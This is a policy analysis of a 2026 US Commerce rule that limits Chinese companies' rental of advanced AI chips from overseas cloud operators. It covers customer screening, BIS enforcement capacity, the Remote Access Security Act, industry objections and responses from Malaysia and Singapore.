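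Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% didn't ask for any. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Many firms were insensitive even to obvious risks. Mentioning the rules and penalties made no difference, while offering extra money made firms less likely to ask for certified documents. *Banking Bad?*, a later study by the same researchers, found that banks' responses also depended little on how risky the applicant looked.

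The percentages don't transfer directly to cloud operators. The experiment recorded only replies to a first email, and some firms that seemed careless might have asked for documents before completing a sale. A shell company is also cheap and can be sold in minutes, while a neocloud spends weeks negotiating a contract for 800 chips, meets the customer's engineers and keeps dealing with them afterwards. The neocloud also needs a continuing supply of American chips, which gives BIS leverage that no regulator had over most of the firms in the study.

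However, cloud operators face a harder test than the firms in the experiment in two respects. Those firms only had to ask for an identity document, whereas the neocloud needed a shareholders' agreement and a Chinese annual report to find Customer A's parent company, even though Customer A's documents were genuine. Cloud operators also have much more money at stake. Customer A pays $13.1 million a year, 40% of the neocloud's income, so a reviewer who wants to refuse such a customer will face resistance from the sales director.

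A Chinese group that wants to hide behind a Singapore or Cayman Islands company first has to obtain one, which was easy in the experiment.

A determined group can also apply to one operator after another. If each operator has a 90% chance of detecting a well-prepared front company, independently of the others, a group that approaches ten operators has a 65% chance of being accepted by at least one. Operators currently screen each customer without knowing whether others have refused it. They could reduce the group's chances by reporting refusals to BIS, so that the next operator would know about them.

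Large rentals are harder to hide than small ones. Thousands of operators might rent someone 100 chips, but few can supply 15,000 Blackwells, and an unknown company asking for that many would attract questions from the operator, its bank and its chip supplier. A customer that hides its identity also risks losing the cluster halfway through a training run. The checks will probably stop the biggest Chinese companies from secretly renting huge clusters abroad, but a smaller company with a convincing front company and a few million dollars may evade them.

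### BIS's inspectors

If warnings alone don't change firms' behavior, as in the shell-company experiment, compliance depends largely on whether anyone inspects the firms. Grunewald and Fist (2025) reported in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that BIS had a single export control officer covering Southeast Asia and Australasia. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved projects once, at one a week, would take that officer more than two years, even with no other duties. Agents from elsewhere can help with large cases, as they did with Megaspeed, but they can't provide routine inspections.

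Inspectors now have to compare customer files with access logs as well as count servers, so a few accountants might be more useful to BIS than another officer who does physical inspections.

BIS also has to enforce a text it didn't write. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan they had never seen this at BIS. Operators have dozens of questions about the wording, and BIS may have to ask the Treasury Department and the National Security Council what they meant before it can answer.

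Politics can delay enforcement even when BIS has the evidence. On the day the rule came out, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). An operator deciding how seriously to take the rule will notice both Trump's remark and the fact that BIS did eventually list Megaspeed.

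### The case for wider controls

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act argue that it is inconsistent to bar a company from buying a chip but let it rent the same one. FDD Action, a group that lobbies for a robust US foreign policy, endorses the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It argues that Chinese companies have already used the cloud to train models on American chips, and that controls on shipments alone can't stop this. The group wants the government to prohibit such access, make cloud providers check their customers and establish clear authority to enforce the ban.

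The endorsement dates from June, and the November rule has since met part of this demand. The Act would still add authority over data centers in the United States and over rentals below the threshold. It would also give BIS a firmer legal basis if an operator challenges the agency in court.

The letter from ARI, which representatives of three other policy organizations also signed, makes a military argument based on China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages companies to adapt commercial technology for the armed forces. The letter cites a Georgetown University review of thousands of AI contracts from the Chinese military, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership. A list of defense contractors would miss most of those suppliers, which is a good reason to base the control on a company's headquarters. But the review doesn't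 show that most Chinese AI companies work for the military. The headquarters test treats a private online retailer from Shenzhen the same as a private army supplier from Shenzhen, unless the retailer runs only recommender systems.

IAPS supports the Act but wants the Senate to add managed platforms to the bill's definition of cloud services and keep its limit to items on the Commerce Control List. This combination seems right, because managed platforms are the easiest services to monitor. Extending the Act to every item subject to the EAR would mostly add ordinary software and legal work.

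Supporters of the November rule include John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, who called it "an important step" in a statement on the committee's page *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

### Objections and replies

The example operator can afford its checks, at about 1% of income, and banks have done similar work for decades, so the cost of compliance is not a strong objection. Uncertainty about the rule costs more, because it makes lenders cautious and leads operators to refuse customers who aren't covered. BIS could reduce that uncertainty at little expense by saying whether customers' computing is counted together and what "robust" checks include. In Malaysia, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for this kind of guidance the day the rule took effect.

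Companies also warn that controls drive customers away from American technology. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, made this argument in a September letter to congressional leaders, saying that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" does harm, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The letter opposed a bill on tracking chips' locations, but the concern also applies to remote access. A Japanese bank, for example, might reasonably prefer a supplier that doesn't ask about the bank's ownership.

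Some of the customer losses are intended. Freshfields explains that the old gap in the rules encouraged data centers to build businesses around renting chips to companies that couldn't import them, so an operator that loses such a customer loses business that depended on the gap. This doesn't apply to the Japanese bank. For customers like that, the best protection is to keep the questions short and stop once the operator has confirmed the parent company.

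A related fear is that Chinese companies, and eventually the data centers that serve them, will switch to chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. In the short run they may not be able to get enough. The ARI letter quotes a Tencent executive who called limited supplies of chips and computing the company's most severe problem in developing AI. Tencent also rents Blackwells in Japan, which suggests that it can't get equally good chips at home.

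The objection gets stronger over several years, because a company that can't rely on American chips has more reason to pay for Chinese ones and help improve them. But looser controls might not prevent that. Nvidia said that licenses granted in May for H200 sales to China had attracted little interest, and such sales made up less than 1% of its data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call. Permission to buy an older American chip evidently wasn't enough to win those customers back. American chipmakers' losses from the November rule are therefore likely to come from lower demand for their newest chips in overseas data centers.

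Opposing critics can point out that the government restricts rentals while allowing H200 sales to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the sales policy gives China high-end chips it wouldn't otherwise have and makes enforcement harder. It also calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies trying to avoid the limits on shipments. One can defend both policies because H200 exports need licenses with conditions, and the most advanced rented chips are much faster than the H200. This defense is weaker for customer A, which wants to rent the same chip that BIS may allow its parent to import.

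The Chinese government argued earlier in 2026 that American chip bills would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order" and disrupt supply chains. Controls do disrupt supply chains, but American officials would answer that China's military and intelligence agencies are the reason for them. The practical danger for an operator is that China could use its own laws to stop customers from handing over ownership records.

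Malaysia has the most to lose among the five countries on the new license list. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts data center and cloud investment at RM123.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Projects that depended on having Chinese AI companies as tenants are now at risk. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing rules and how they apply to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

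Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position on 1 December, saying Malaysia accepts the rule for American companies but rejects limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The rule does nearly the opposite, excluding American companies from the license requirement and applying it to everyone else. Malaysia can't cancel a requirement that falls on the seller, but its complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, even though BIS can punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. BIS could address the complaint by extending the exclusion to foreign operators that pass regular inspections.

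Singapore's role has mostly been enforcement. Shortly before the rule came out, its government confirmed it had investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia, ABC News reports. A law against false declarations can be used against lying about where a server is going, but probably not against honestly renting it to a Chinese company after it arrives. BIS will need more help from both governments than it did in the smuggling cases, because its officers cannot force a Malaysian data center to open its customer files.
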